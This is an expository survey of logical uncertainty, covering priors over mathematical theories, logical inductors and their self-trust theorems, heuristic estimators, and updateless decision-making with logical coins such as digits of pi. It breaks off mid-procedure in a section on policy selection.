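A reasoner can get a credence for every mathematical statement by spreading credence over whole mathematical theories. In logic, a theory is a set of sentences in a formal language. It is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and complete if it contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A of the language. A complete, consistent theory resembles one of Pettigrew's possible worlds, except that it covers every sentence of the language and never violates the laws of logic. In the most literal Bayesian proposal, the reasoner divides its credence among such theories. When someone proves a theorem, the reasoner conditions on it and discards the theories in which it is false.

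### Coherence across a whole language

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) calls credences coherent with respect to a set of axioms if they obey the usual rules of probability and equal 1 for every sentence that the axioms prove. The logician Haim Gaifman worked out the mathematics of such credences in 1964.

Gaifman showed that coherent credences can always be represented as weights on the complete, consistent theories that include the axioms. The credence in a sentence A is the total weight of the theories that contain A.

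These conditions allow doubt only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Peano's axioms, the usual ones for arithmetic, settle the output of every calculation that finishes, so a reasoner whose credences are coherent with respect to them is certain of every digit of pi, as if it had already had unlimited time to think. To learn anything about pi by conditioning on theorems, the reasoner has to start with less than arithmetic, for example with pure logic.

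### Drawing a theory at random

In 2012 Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, described a prior that starts this way. It comes from a process that builds a theory at random:

1. Draw a sentence by picking its symbols at random according to a simple grammar, which makes shorter sentences likelier.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat for ever.

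The credence in A is the probability that the process eventually keeps A. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent set, so the process will eventually draw it and keep it. If the process has kept A, and A implies B, it can no longer keep "not B", so it will eventually keep B. The result is always a complete, consistent theory, and the credences are coherent.

Demski rejected the simpler idea of numbering all the sentences and predicting their truth values as a string of bits, using a general-purpose prior over bit strings. His reason was that such a prior does not depend on what the bits stand for, so it would leave some credence on a sentence's negation even after the reasoner had accepted the sentence.

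The random process gives every theory with finitely many axioms a positive probability, because it might first draw a sentence that joins the axioms with "and". There are infinitely many Peano axioms, and no single sentence in the language of arithmetic is equivalent to all of them. But a computer can list them, so a later version of the prior, presented in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, draws random computer programs instead of sentences. It treats each program's output as a list of claims and keeps the list if it is consistent with the earlier ones. If a 1,000-bit program lists the axioms of a consistent theory, the first random string of bits has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of beginning with that program, in which case the process keeps the whole list. So every consistent theory that a computer can list has a positive probability, which evidence can raise even if it starts out tiny.

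### Conditioning on a proved implication

Suppose a reasoner knows of no connection between two sentences of arithmetic, A and B. In this small example, the process draws only A, B and their negations, and each "not" makes a sentence half as likely. A and B therefore each have a 1/3 chance of being drawn, and "not A" and "not B" each have a 1/6 chance. In one run, the process might draw B and keep it, draw "not B" and discard it, then draw A and keep it. It draws each sentence before its negation two times in three. Suppose a mathematician then proves that A implies B.

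| Theory | Credence before the proof | Credence after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4/9 | 4/7 |
| A and not B | 2/9 | 0 |
| not A and B | 2/9 | 2/7 |
| not A and not B | 1/9 | 1/7 |

The credence in B rises from 2/3 to 6/7, and the credence in A falls from 2/3 to 4/7. The fall is reasonable, since A is now known to have a consequence that might be false. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* gives the real example of the Banach-Tarski paradox, in which the axiom of choice implies that a ball can be cut into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size as the original. Learning this may make people doubt the axiom.

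The same effect leaves the reasoner open to manipulation. Proving that A has ten separate consequences, each with a credence of 2/3, lowers the credence in A to about 3%. Proving that many other sentences imply A would raise it instead. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* argues that someone who presents only valid proofs can push credences arbitrarily far in this way. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a later prior that limits this manipulation. Any undecided sentence might be the next one drawn, so its credence never falls below the chance of that draw, whatever order the proofs come in.

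A more basic problem is that the reasoner in the example cannot accept the axioms from which the mathematician argued. A few simple axioms of arithmetic settle every digit of pi. Call their conjunction Q, and suppose the 87,653rd digit is even. "If Q, then the digit is even" is then a theorem of pure logic, so Demski's prior gives it credence 1 before anyone has calculated the digit. The reasoner can therefore doubt the digit only by doubting Q, and once it accepts Q, it becomes certain of every digit. The designer of the successor program, by contrast, was fully confident in arithmetic but had a credence of 0.5 in "even".

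### Approximating the prior

No computer can run Demski's process exactly, because no general procedure can tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. A search for contradictions may find one, but if it finds nothing, it may not have run long enough.

Demski proposed estimating the credence in a sentence A by repeated sampling. A program draws sentences until it gets A or "not A". After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for a fixed time and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. When the run ends, it records the result, increases the search time, and starts again. The share of runs that end in A converges to the exact credence because every contradiction has a finite proof, so undetected contradictions become rarer as the search time increases. But the program cannot in general determine how close its estimate is to the exact credence.

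These approximations can give intermediate probabilities to sentences that have probability 0 or 1 under the exact prior. When a proof is too long to find in the time allowed, they treat the sentence as if it were unprovable. Demski expected that credence in a universal claim would then tend to rise as the reasoner verified more instances, but he could not make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

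He conceded that under the exact prior, even endless confirming instances need not raise the credence in a universal claim to 1. One example is the claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from Peano's axioms. If the axioms are consistent, they prove every instance of this claim, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they do not prove the claim itself. Some of the random theories therefore contain both the axioms and the claim's negation, and checking more numbers never eliminates them.

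Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a prior that would allow a reasoner to confirm universal claims. They adopted another of Gaifman's conditions, which for numbers amounts to this:

P(every number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(all the numbers up to n have F).

Hutter and his co-authors also wanted sentences that might be true to have positive credence. The strongest version of this requirement covers every sentence that is true in some model, and it conflicts with Gaifman's condition. For example, the negation of Gödel's unprovable claim is consistent with the axioms, but Gaifman's condition gives it a credence of 0 once the reasoner accepts the axioms. They therefore settled for a weaker version, proved that some priors meet both this version and Gaifman's condition, and constructed examples.

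Their prior turned out to be impossible to compute, even by endless approximation. If a reasoner accepts the basic facts of arithmetic and satisfies Gaifman's condition, it gives credence 1 to any true claim that every number has some checkable property, because it gives credence 1 to each finite set of instances. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. The twin prime conjecture has the more complex form "for every n there is an m", since it says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. If a claim of this form is true, a search will find a suitable m for each n, so the reasoner gives the whole claim credence 1 too.

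Will Sawin and Demski proved that no computer can approximate credences like these. They did so in July 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) made the result public. If a computable process converges to credence 1 in every true claim of the simpler form, and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it must also converge to arbitrarily low credences in some short, true claims of the more complex form. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the result in *Logical Induction* as the reason the prior of Hutter and his co-authors has no computable approximation. The theorem does not apply to Demski's own prior, which leaves some true universal claims short of certainty. It implies that any coherent prior without this weakness would be either impossible to approximate or badly wrong about other truths.

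### Sensible credences before the proof

Convergence also does little to constrain the credences along the way. *Inductive Coherence* points out that an approximation could give a theorem any credence until it proved the theorem, and still be coherent in the limit. It could assign credence 0.999 to the 87,653rd digit of pi being even until it finished calculating the digit. At that credence, the designer would value the bet on the digit at 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100, or −$89.90, and would write a successor that refuses to pay.

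Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, reports an objection by Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley, that Demski's prior gets frequencies wrong. A reasoner that learns only that exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ numbered, logically unrelated sentences are true should have a credence of about 0.9 in each. Under Demski's prior, however, each sentence is as likely to be true as false until the sampling process draws the statistic. Fair coin tosses would practically never make 90% of the sentences true, so nearly all the runs that contain the statistic are ones that drew it early. The process then keeps tossing fair coins for the sentences it meets. By the time it has settled about 2 × 10⁹⁹ of them, half of those are false, which uses up the permitted 10%, and it must make all the rest true.

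If the process reached the sentences in a uniformly random order, each would still have a 90% chance of being true. But it tends to reach sentences with short descriptions first, so the credence in those sentences stays near 0.5. The reasoner would therefore think sentence number 0, or one whose long number has a compact formula, far more likely to be an exception than a sentence picked at random. This is bad for bets about pi, since people asked for a "distant digit" usually choose a position that is easy to write down.

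Participants in the workshop that Hahn describes also considered a mathematician with a finite memory, who keeps only some sentences in mind and must respect only proofs that use those sentences alone. Such a mathematician can accept Peano's axioms but doubt their more distant consequences. Many sets of credences are coherent in this weaker sense. Christiano suggested choosing the set that maximizes a quantity similar to entropy, which roughly means the least committed credences, with shorter sentences counting for more. Hahn presents this and the other ideas as unfinished.

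MIRI's *New report* (June 2014) announced a fuller proposal by Christiano for a tractable algorithm that assigns credences to sentences of logic and updates them on observations. He relaxed the demand for consistency so that a reasoner with limited resources need not know every consequence of the axioms, while trying to preserve its ability to draw useful inferences and learn correctly from evidence. According to MIRI's summary, he also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains physical observations, which would let a reasoner's observations inform its beliefs about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues object in *Logical Induction* that proposals of this kind, including Hacking's, still leave open what the credences should be while an implication is suspected but unproved.

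*Inductive Coherence* partly fills that gap. It requires that when a fast program can list pairs of equivalent claims, the credences in each pair converge about as early in the list as the program can identify them, without waiting for the proofs, which may be enormously long. A computable approximation to the program-drawing version of Demski's prior meets this requirement. But "early" is measured in rounds of approximation, and a single round may take exponentially long. The requirement also does not ensure a credence of 10% in "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7", because the relevant pattern is a frequency, not a logical relation. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* gives a proof sketch, with an admitted gap, that the program-drawing version lacks the standard prior's good properties for predicting observations. *Logical Induction* later handled frequencies as well, using a market-based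 approach.

### Choosing with a logical prior

Meanwhile, others were trying to use logical priors to make decisions. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* had called for a permanent logical prior and raised the question of what it could look like.

One concrete model appeared in 2012. It takes all the sentences of arithmetic up to some enormous length, and defines a "logical world" as any way of marking each of them true or false. It then goes through a finite but still longer list of theorems, discards the worlds that these show to be contradictory, and gives the rest equal credence. For each policy, the agent calculates

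Σ P(physical world) × P(payoff given the policy) × payoff,

where the sum runs over physical worlds and possible payoffs, and the middle term comes from the logical worlds. It follows the policy with the highest total. A special rule guarantees that the middle term always exists. If the agent's credence that it will follow some policy is 0, it must follow that policy at once. The agent never has to do so, because the true logical world always survives the list of theorems, and whatever the agent actually does is true there.

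The model is finite, so a large enough computer could run it. But the equal credences were only a placeholder, and the model's author did not know whether they would converge as the permitted length of sentences grew. A digit whose calculation fits within the list of theorems is already certain, so it cannot serve as a logical coin. For counterfactual mugging, the author would have used a different prior that assumed sensible credences about distant digits.

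*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a more general attempt that Vladimir Slepnev and Christiano made at another MIRI workshop in September 2013. They wanted an agent that would pay in a counterfactual mugging decided by the parity of a digit of pi, but would calculate the same digit if offered an ordinary bet on it. The prior had to give weight to inconsistent theories, since one of the two parities is logically impossible.

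They first tried building theories one axiom at a time while checking only for short proofs of a contradiction. This method can get stuck. If the theory so far is inconsistent but has no short proof of a contradiction, adding A and adding "not A" may each make a short proof possible, which leaves no way to continue. They then tried scoring theories by how many consistency requirements they met. Under this rule, "if A were true, B would be true" holds whenever the best theory containing both A and B scores as well as the best theory containing A. But Peano's axioms are consistent both with the claim that they are consistent and with its negation, so both met this condition.

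In the version they kept, the agent gives weights to several incomplete theories, such as Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". It then samples valid proofs from them, shorter ones more often. Among the sampled proofs that derive a payoff from a given action, the share that derive a particular payoff is the agent's credence in that payoff if it takes the action. Like the earlier rule that Omega should believe the shorter of two conflicting proofs, this method relies on the hope that the sensible conclusions have the shortest proofs. Dai's doubt about that rule applies here too.

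Because this agent gives the two parities equal weight, it would still accept an ordinary bet on the digit as if it were a coin toss. Slepnev and Christiano therefore had the agent choose a program to run instead of an action, an idea they took from Dai. A program that calculates the digit and bets accordingly wins in both theories, so the agent prefers it to guessing. In the mugging, paying when asked has the higher expected payoff across the two theories, so the agent runs a program that pays. They called the algorithm UDT1.5, for updateless decision theory, and kept the version number modest in case the algorithm proved wrong.

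The algorithm gives these answers only "given a suitable prior", and the notes do not specify which theories to include or how to weight them. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* replaced the prior in 2016. *Open problem* describes the remaining task as finding a "thin" logical prior that a computer can evaluate. This prior should incorporate only a fixed set of logical facts, yet give reasonable answers about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. These aims are in tension because sensible credences about mathematics generally take some calculation, and each further calculation may settle a digit on which the designer would have wanted to bet.

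## How a logical inductor revises its beliefs (2016 to 2024)

A reasoner with a prior over mathematical theories revises its credences only when someone proves a theorem, but the logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues can also revise theirs by computing for longer. Their credences are daily prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The prices must prevent any efficient trader with bounded losses from making unbounded profits. This condition applies to the whole sequence of prices, so it limits how credences can change over time. A logically omniscient reasoner who conditionalizes is consistent over time in a strong sense: its present credence always equals the average of the credences it expects to have later. A logical inductor has much of this consistency in its beliefs, but only approximately and in the long run.

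### Price changes without new theorems

Suppose that only one trader deals in shares of "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even". It buys 10 × (0.6 − price) shares, and sells when this number is negative. The market settles at a price of 0.60, where the trader does nothing. The next day a second trader arrives, which buys 5 × (0.9 − price) shares. The two orders now cancel when

10 × (0.6 − price) + 5 × (0.9 − price) = 0,

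which gives a price of 0.70. The inductor has become more confident that the digit is even, although nobody has proved anything about it.

These figures are invented, but Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm works similarly. It brings in more traders over time, and each day it searches for prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth is. Some traders respond to patterns in the prices. For example, a trader might buy shares that cost about $0.80 because sentences at that price have come true 90% of the time. Several sets of prices can balance the orders, and the new credence then depends on which set the algorithm finds first. This process doesn't look like learning a sentence E and moving to the old credence given E.

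### Conditional credences

An inductor does have conditional credences, which Garrabrant and colleagues define by the usual ratio:

Pₙ(A given B) = Pₙ(A and B) / Pₙ(B), up to a maximum of 1,

where Pₙ is the credence on day n. The maximum is necessary because an inductor may take a while to learn how "and" works. On day 17 it might have a credence of 0.12 in "A and B" but only 0.01 in B, and the ratio would be 12. If the credence in B is 0, they set the conditional credence to 1, which one can justify on the ground that anything follows from a contradiction.

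"Logical Induction" proves that if one conditions each day's credences of a logical inductor on a sentence B, the new sequence is a logical inductor for the original theory with B added. The same holds for an infinite list of further axioms, provided that a fast program can write out the list and that one conditions day n's credences on the first n of them. For example, conditioning an inductor for pure logic on the Peano axioms gives an inductor for arithmetic. The standard prior for predicting strings of bits cannot safely be conditioned this way, because its credence that the first n axioms are all true shrinks toward 0 as n grows, whereas an inductor's credence stays above some fixed positive number if the axioms are consistent.

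Despite this result, a logical inductor need not learn by conditioning. If its credence in A given B is 0.7 today and a proof of B appears tomorrow, its credence in A may then be 0.6 or 0.8, because another day of trading can also change it. The conditioned sequence and the original one are both inductors for a theory that includes B, but two inductors for the same theory can disagree on any particular day.

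It is also not much use when B is false. If the digit is even, adding "the digit is odd" to arithmetic produces an inconsistent theory. The ratio may still give sensible numbers while the inductor is unsure whether the digit is odd. But if its credence in "odd" falls to 0, the definition gives a conditional credence of 1 to everything, including "the successor pays" and "the successor refuses", so Omega could not use these credences to decide what the successor would have done.

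### Expecting one's later credences

A logical inductor is a computer program, so its future prices are the outputs of a computation, and it can have credences about them like any others. To turn these into an expected value for some quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues add up its credences that X exceeds each of a series of thresholds:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)].

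For example, if an inductor assigned probability 1 to X being 0.35 on day 10, it would also assign probability 1 to X exceeding each of the first four thresholds (0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) and probability 0 to X exceeding any of the other six, so its expected value for X would be 0.4. The rounding error shrinks as n increases. The expected value also stays between 0 and 1 even if the inductor's probabilities do not yet reflect that X can have only one value.

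They then prove two closely related theorems about a later day m:

- Expected future expectations: Eₙ(X) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(X)).
- No expected net update: Pₙ(A) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(A)).

The first means that the inductor's expected value for X today is close to what it expects that expected value to be on day m. The second applies this to the credence in a sentence. In these theorems, X and A are each the nth item on a list that a fast program can write out, and m depends on n in a way the inductor can calculate quickly enough. The sign ≈ means the gap between the two sides shrinks to 0 as n grows.

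Let A be "the nth digit of pi is a 7", and let m be a day by which the digit is known. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits, the inductor's credence in A will be about 0.10 on day n and close to 0 or 1 on day m. Let r be its credence on day n that the later value will be close to 1. Its expected later credence is about r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0 = r. This must match its current credence, so r is also about 0.10. The inductor predicts that its credence will change, but the expected change is about zero because a small fall with credence 0.90 balances a large rise with credence 0.10: 0.90 × (−0.10) + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.

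If r were 0.30 instead, a trader could buy a share in A for $0.10 and sell a contract for $0.30 that pays A's price on day m. On that day, the trader would sell the share and use the money to settle the contract.

| Transaction | Digit is a 7 | Digit is not a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader buys a share in A | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Trader sells the contract | +$0.30 | +$0.30 |
| Trader resells the share on day m | +$1.00 | $0 |
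| Trader settles the contract | −$1.00 | $0 |
| Total | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |

A logical inductor can make this mistake occasionally, since the condition on its prices rules out only unlimited profits, but not indefinitely, because a trader could then repeat the deal forever. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the inductor's belief about the 87,653rd digit on a particular day, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their bounds on how soon good behavior sets in are poor.

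### Self-trust and self-reference

A reasoner can expect its future credence to equal its current one on average and still not trust its later judgment. Suppose its credence in A is 0.5 now and will be either 0.9 or 0.1 tomorrow, with equal probability. These average to 0.5, as they should. But the reasoner might also think that A is only 60% likely if tomorrow's credence is 0.9, and 40% likely if it is 0.1. It would then regard tomorrow's credences as too extreme.

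A stronger theorem excludes this in the long run. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the inductor's prices up to day m. Then

Eₙ(X × w) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(X) × w).

In the example, let X be 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise, and let w be 1 if tomorrow's credence is 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.1. The left side is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so an inductor could not keep these credences.

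The self-trust theorem follows from the same idea. Roughly, it is

Pₙ(A given that Pₘ(A) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ allows a shortfall that shrinks to 0. An inductor that now thinks A unlikely should still have a credence of about 0.95 or more in A on the supposition that it will later be more than 95% confident. The exact theorem compares two expected values instead of dividing one by the other. If the inductor thinks it very unlikely that its later credence will exceed p, both values are close to 0, and the theorem says little about the conditional credence.

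Logical inductors do not satisfy the simpler principle of exact trust, which says that given a later credence of y, the present credence must also be y. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proved a principle of this kind within his own formal framework. It fails for logical inductors because arithmetic can express sentences about the inductor's own prices. Let L be the sentence "on day m, the price of L will be below 0.5". If the price is exactly 0.5, L is false. An inductor that supposes its credence in L on day m will be 0.5 should therefore have a present credence of 0 in L, but exact trust requires 0.5.

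On day m, the price of L settles extremely close to 0.5. If the price were noticeably lower, L would be true and traders would buy it. If it were noticeably higher, L would be false and they would sell. They stop trading when they can no longer predict whether the price will be above or below 0.5.

A sharp threshold at 0.5 would select exactly the cases in which L is false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by making the threshold gradual. The weight w is 0 when the later credence is at or below p, rises steadily just above p, and then stays at 1. If the weight starts to rise at 0.49 and reaches 1 at 0.495, it is 1 whether the price of L is slightly below or slightly above 0.5. The inductor's credence in L is then about 0.5, which is more than 0.49, as self-trust requires. If the rise starts at 0.5, a price slightly above 0.5 gets almost no weight, so the theorem places almost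 no constraint on the inductor's credence.

An inductor can therefore trust its later credences in general and still expect to outperform them on sentences like L. This trust extends only to the credences that its own program would produce. If a hardware fault might alter tomorrow's output, the inductor has no reason to believe that output, just as a person who expects to take a mind-altering drug need not adopt the beliefs the drug will cause.

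### Jeffrey's radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had reached a similar view of learning without considering logical uncertainty. He called it "radical probabilism". Conditionalization requires the reasoner to become certain of something, but a person who sees a cloth in dim light may simply become 80% confident that it is red. Jeffrey's rule for such cases is

P_new(B) = c × P_old(B given A) + (1 − c) × P_old(B given not A),

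where c is the new credence in A. For example, a quick test might make a mathematician 95% confident that some number is prime. If her credence in another claim was 0.8 given that the number is prime and 0.2 given that it is not, her new credence in that claim is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

The rule assumes that her credences given A and given "not A" stay the same, but Jeffrey did not think they had to. Someone shown a convincing proof of an astonishing theorem might have to rethink the relations among many other claims, and could not have predicted the result. Jeffrey thought such a change could be rational even if it followed no rule that the person knew beforehand.

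The Lewis-Teller argument does not refute a radical probabilist, because it applies only to planned departures from conditionalization, and nobody can know the result of a long calculation before finishing it. But whoever makes the trade on the digit of pi needs to know only the agent's present prices. A radical probabilist can therefore reject the Lewis-Teller argument and still accept that present credences should match expected later ones.

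A fair bookmaker may not use information that the agent lacks, but it is unclear how this rule applies to mathematics. A logical inductor's future prices follow from its program, so a bookmaker with a faster computer could calculate them without any private information. Logical induction limits traders' computing power rather than their information. It allows every efficient trader, including those that risk some money, and counts only unlimited profits against the inductor.

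Radical probabilism also requires credences to settle down eventually, which conditionalization does not always achieve. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and gives each a credence of 1/2. If the coin is actually fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal again and again, and each time the next toss will move one hypothesis to 2/3 and the other to 1/3. A trader could keep buying shares in a hypothesis at the low price and selling them at the high one forever. A logical inductor's credence in any given sentence must eventually settle down, since otherwise it would lose money in this way. The Bayesian can reply that the prior should have included a fair coin. That is easy to do for coins, but in mathematics it requires finding a good prior over theories, and one could use valid proofs to push the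 credences of Demski's original prior up and down almost at will.

A better Bayesian reply is that all these changes are cases of conditioning on something. If a neighbor phones to report that a burglar alarm went off, one may doubt that it did without doubting that the neighbor called. A Bayesian can add the call to the list of possible events, estimate how likely it was with and without the alarm, and conditionalize on it. The mathematician can treat "the test reported a probable prime" in the same way. With enough extra events of this kind, one can represent any change of credence as conditioning, unless it raises a credence from 0.

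The reply shows that a change in belief can always be described as Bayesian, but not that conditioning produced it. One can estimate a neighbor's reliability beforehand. But when the inductor's price rose from 0.60 to 0.70, the algorithm found the new price by balancing orders, and a Bayesian would have to work backward from 0.70 to find evidence of the right strength. The inductor's self-trust makes its revisions more like conditioning. It already has credences about its later prices, and supposing that the price of an ordinary sentence will be close to 0.70, its present credence in that sentence should also be about 0.70. Thinking for longer is therefore much like conditioning on the result of the thinking, though a reasoner still has to do the thinking to learn the result.

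### Estimates from partial arguments

A logical inductor relies on track records, since traders that have done well have more money to bet. Mathematicians often reason from the structure of a problem instead. For example, about one in a billion whole numbers near e to the power of a billion is prime, so a stretch of a trillion such numbers should contain about 1,000 primes, although proving even a rough version of this might require an impossibly long search. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask how such estimates should change as arguments come in. A heuristic estimator, still hypothetical, would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess, without looking for arguments of its own.

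The main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is known, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90, because the digits from 0 to 9 average 4.5. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 lowers it to 90 again. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

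Christiano and his co-authors want an estimator to be unable to predict its own errors. Write G(Y given S) for its estimate of Y from a set of arguments S. They propose two conditions, of which the first is "iterated estimation":

G(G(Y given S) given T) = G(Y given T), whenever T is part of S.

For example, before the estimator is given the first proof, it should expect its next estimate to be 90. This condition is the counterpart of no expected net update, but it has to hold exactly and from the start. The second condition, "error orthogonality", resembles the inductor theorem with weights. It requires that no estimate based on some of the arguments in S helps to predict the error of an estimate based on all of them. An estimator that was given a proof of the first digit but kept its estimate at 90 would violate this condition, because a first digit of 9 would suggest that 90 was 4.5 too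 low.

These conditions may be too easy to satisfy. An estimator could detect a question about its own later estimate and repeat its present one, which would meet the first condition without any general understanding of its own reasoning. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether such tricks would still work if the estimator also had to respect proofs and treat sums consistently. The conditions are also hard to use in designing an estimator because they always involve its estimates of its own output.

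Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring the errors to average out over a known range of problems. This requirement causes a problem for estimates of the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To calculate the permanent, one picks an entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible choices. Linear regression combines three simple estimates of the permanent in a way that meets the requirement. But for a 3-by-3 grid with a single 1 and eight 0s, the combined estimate is slightly negative, even though the permanent can't be negative when none of the entries is. A more natural way of combining the three avoids negative estimates for such grids, but its errors don't average out. The researchers concluded that requiring errors to average out was unlikely to succeed.

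Most of the authors worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which dates most of this research to 2023. ARC's later work has the more practical goal of estimating a quantity from its structure about as accurately as random sampling would. ARC reports fairly general methods for doing this, developed on averages of random products. Matching the accuracy of sampling is a useful test of an estimator, but it does not provide the missing rule for revising estimates as new arguments arrive.

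### Later credences and later choices

Self-trust gives an inductor a reason to leave many decisions to its later self. Suppose the program in the successor example uses a logical inductor and assigns credence 0.5 to "the digit is even". If someone offers it an ordinary bet on either parity, it should let its successor calculate the digit and choose, since it expects the successor to win.

In counterfactual mugging, the program has just as much reason to trust the successor's credence. If the successor becomes nearly certain that the digit is even, the program expects the digit to be even. But paying is a good policy at the program's own credence of 0.5, so it still prefers a successor that will pay, even though the successor will see only a loss of $100. Self-trust still holds, because the program's credence was the average of the credences it expected the successor to have.

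A successor that pays and one that refuses can have the same credences every day and both satisfy all of these theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm does not make decisions, even about what to think about. Choosing between the two successors requires a rule that turns credences into actions and specifies which day's credences to use.

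## Choosing a policy before doing the mathematics (2016 to 2025)

If an inductor is to act on earlier credences, someone has to choose how early those credences should be. The choice is hardest when a reasoner has known a mathematical fact for so long that it has no earlier uncertainty about that fact to use.

### A digit the agent already knows

A version of counterfactual mugging from 2016 uses the number 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. The agent knows that the first of them is a 2. Omega shows the agent its source code, which calculates the leading digit and asks for $10 if it is even. If the digit is odd, the code predicts whether the agent would have paid in the even case, and gives it $9 if so. Whether a policy of paying is worthwhile depends on the credence one uses:

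| Source of the credence | Credence in "even" | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows | 1 | −$10 |
| Treating the parity as a coin toss | 0.5 | −$0.50 |
| Benford's law | 0.391 | +$1.57 |

Benford's law describes the leading digits of many kinds of numbers, including powers of 2. Small digits are more common, and a leading digit d has a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). Adding the frequencies for 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives 0.391.

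In the solution proposed with the case, the agent first checks that it would still be playing this game if the digit were odd, since Omega might not exist in that case. Then it has to decide how much weight the odd case deserves. It can't work this out from within either case, because there the digit's parity is already certain. The agent should therefore imagine not knowing the leading digit. By Benford's law, its credence that the digit is even would then be 0.391, so it should pay.

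This answer depends on how much the agent imagines forgetting. If it forgot Benford's law along with the digit, its credence would be 0.5 and it should refuse. One commenter suggested asking instead which numbers Omega might have used. If Omega was equally likely to use a tower of powers or a digit of pi, the credence in "even" is about 0.446, and paying is worth $0.53. This answer is definite, but it relies on uncertainty about Omega, so it doesn't apply when everyone knows that Omega would use this number.

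### A fixed prior that can still learn

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* describes the general problem as "dumb" agents not wanting to become "smart" ones. Any agent that proves more theorems over time and always acts on its latest credences can face this problem.

The proposed remedy is again a permanent logical prior, but one designed so that a proof counts as ordinary evidence. Suppose the prior treats "the digit is 0" through "the digit is 9" as ten unrelated claims. Its credences in them might then add up to 2. If it is a theorem that exactly one of the claims is true, the design guarantees that conditioning on "this theorem is provable" makes the credences add up to 1.

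The agent conditions on the theorem's provability rather than directly on its truth, so that a proof counts equally as evidence whoever finds it. If another computer runs the same theorem prover, the agent should trust that computer's results as much as its own. If nobody in other possible worlds is predicting what the agent does in this one, its policy for this world will be close to an updating agent's.

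A computer can calculate this prior. The construction draws sentences at random, as Demski's did, but rejects a sentence only if it conflicts with earlier ones under a simple logic of provability, in which a program can always detect a conflict. The prior therefore contains very little logical information at first. The construction does not ensure that its early credences are sensible, and *Naturalistic Logical Updates* leaves open whether they converge to coherent ones as more theorems are proved.

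### Directing a smarter successor

Logical inductors have more sensible early credences, but Garrabrant (2017) found in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that they do not make consistent choices. In one of his examples, an agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor does not. The agent chooses between $5 and $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives up to $100, depending on how sure the predictor is that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

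The best policy is to take $10 when the bit is 1 and $5 when it is 0, which earns an average of (110 + 5)/2 = $57.50. An agent that acts on its latest credences learns to take $10 every time, which earns $10. It does this because when the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0, and when the bit is 0, the $100 is not on offer. People face the same problem when they have no secret to hide but refuse to answer a question so that their silence won't give them away when they do have one.

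A Bayesian agent could go back to its prior and use it to choose a policy. Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor has no such prior, because its credences come from trading as well as from new theorems. One attempt to supply a prior used a "universal inductor", which *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes as, roughly, a logical inductor that is given no theorems. This did not provide the kind of ignorance needed. A universal inductor gives simple patterns higher probability, and a string that has matched pi for a long time is far simpler if it continues to match pi than if it departs from it. The credences of a powerful universal inductor therefore already reflect the distant digits of pi, even if it does not represent them as the results of arithmetic.

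*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) gives a more basic reason why mathematics is harder than coin tosses. In the usual models of updateless choice, the agent is logically omniscient before it observes anything, so it can list an action for every possible observation, and its later selves only have to follow the list. But an agent that is still learning mathematics has later selves that are smarter than it is. It cannot list a response to every theorem they might prove, so it has to choose a program that it does not fully understand and hope that the program will pursue its goals. The post compares this to a person having to direct a more powerful AI.

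### Policy selection

Demski, writing as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed using two stages of the same logical inductor. The early stage chooses a policy, and the policy determines how to use the credences of the later stage. Let n be the day on which the agent has to act, and let f(n) be a much earlier day. The procedure is as follows:

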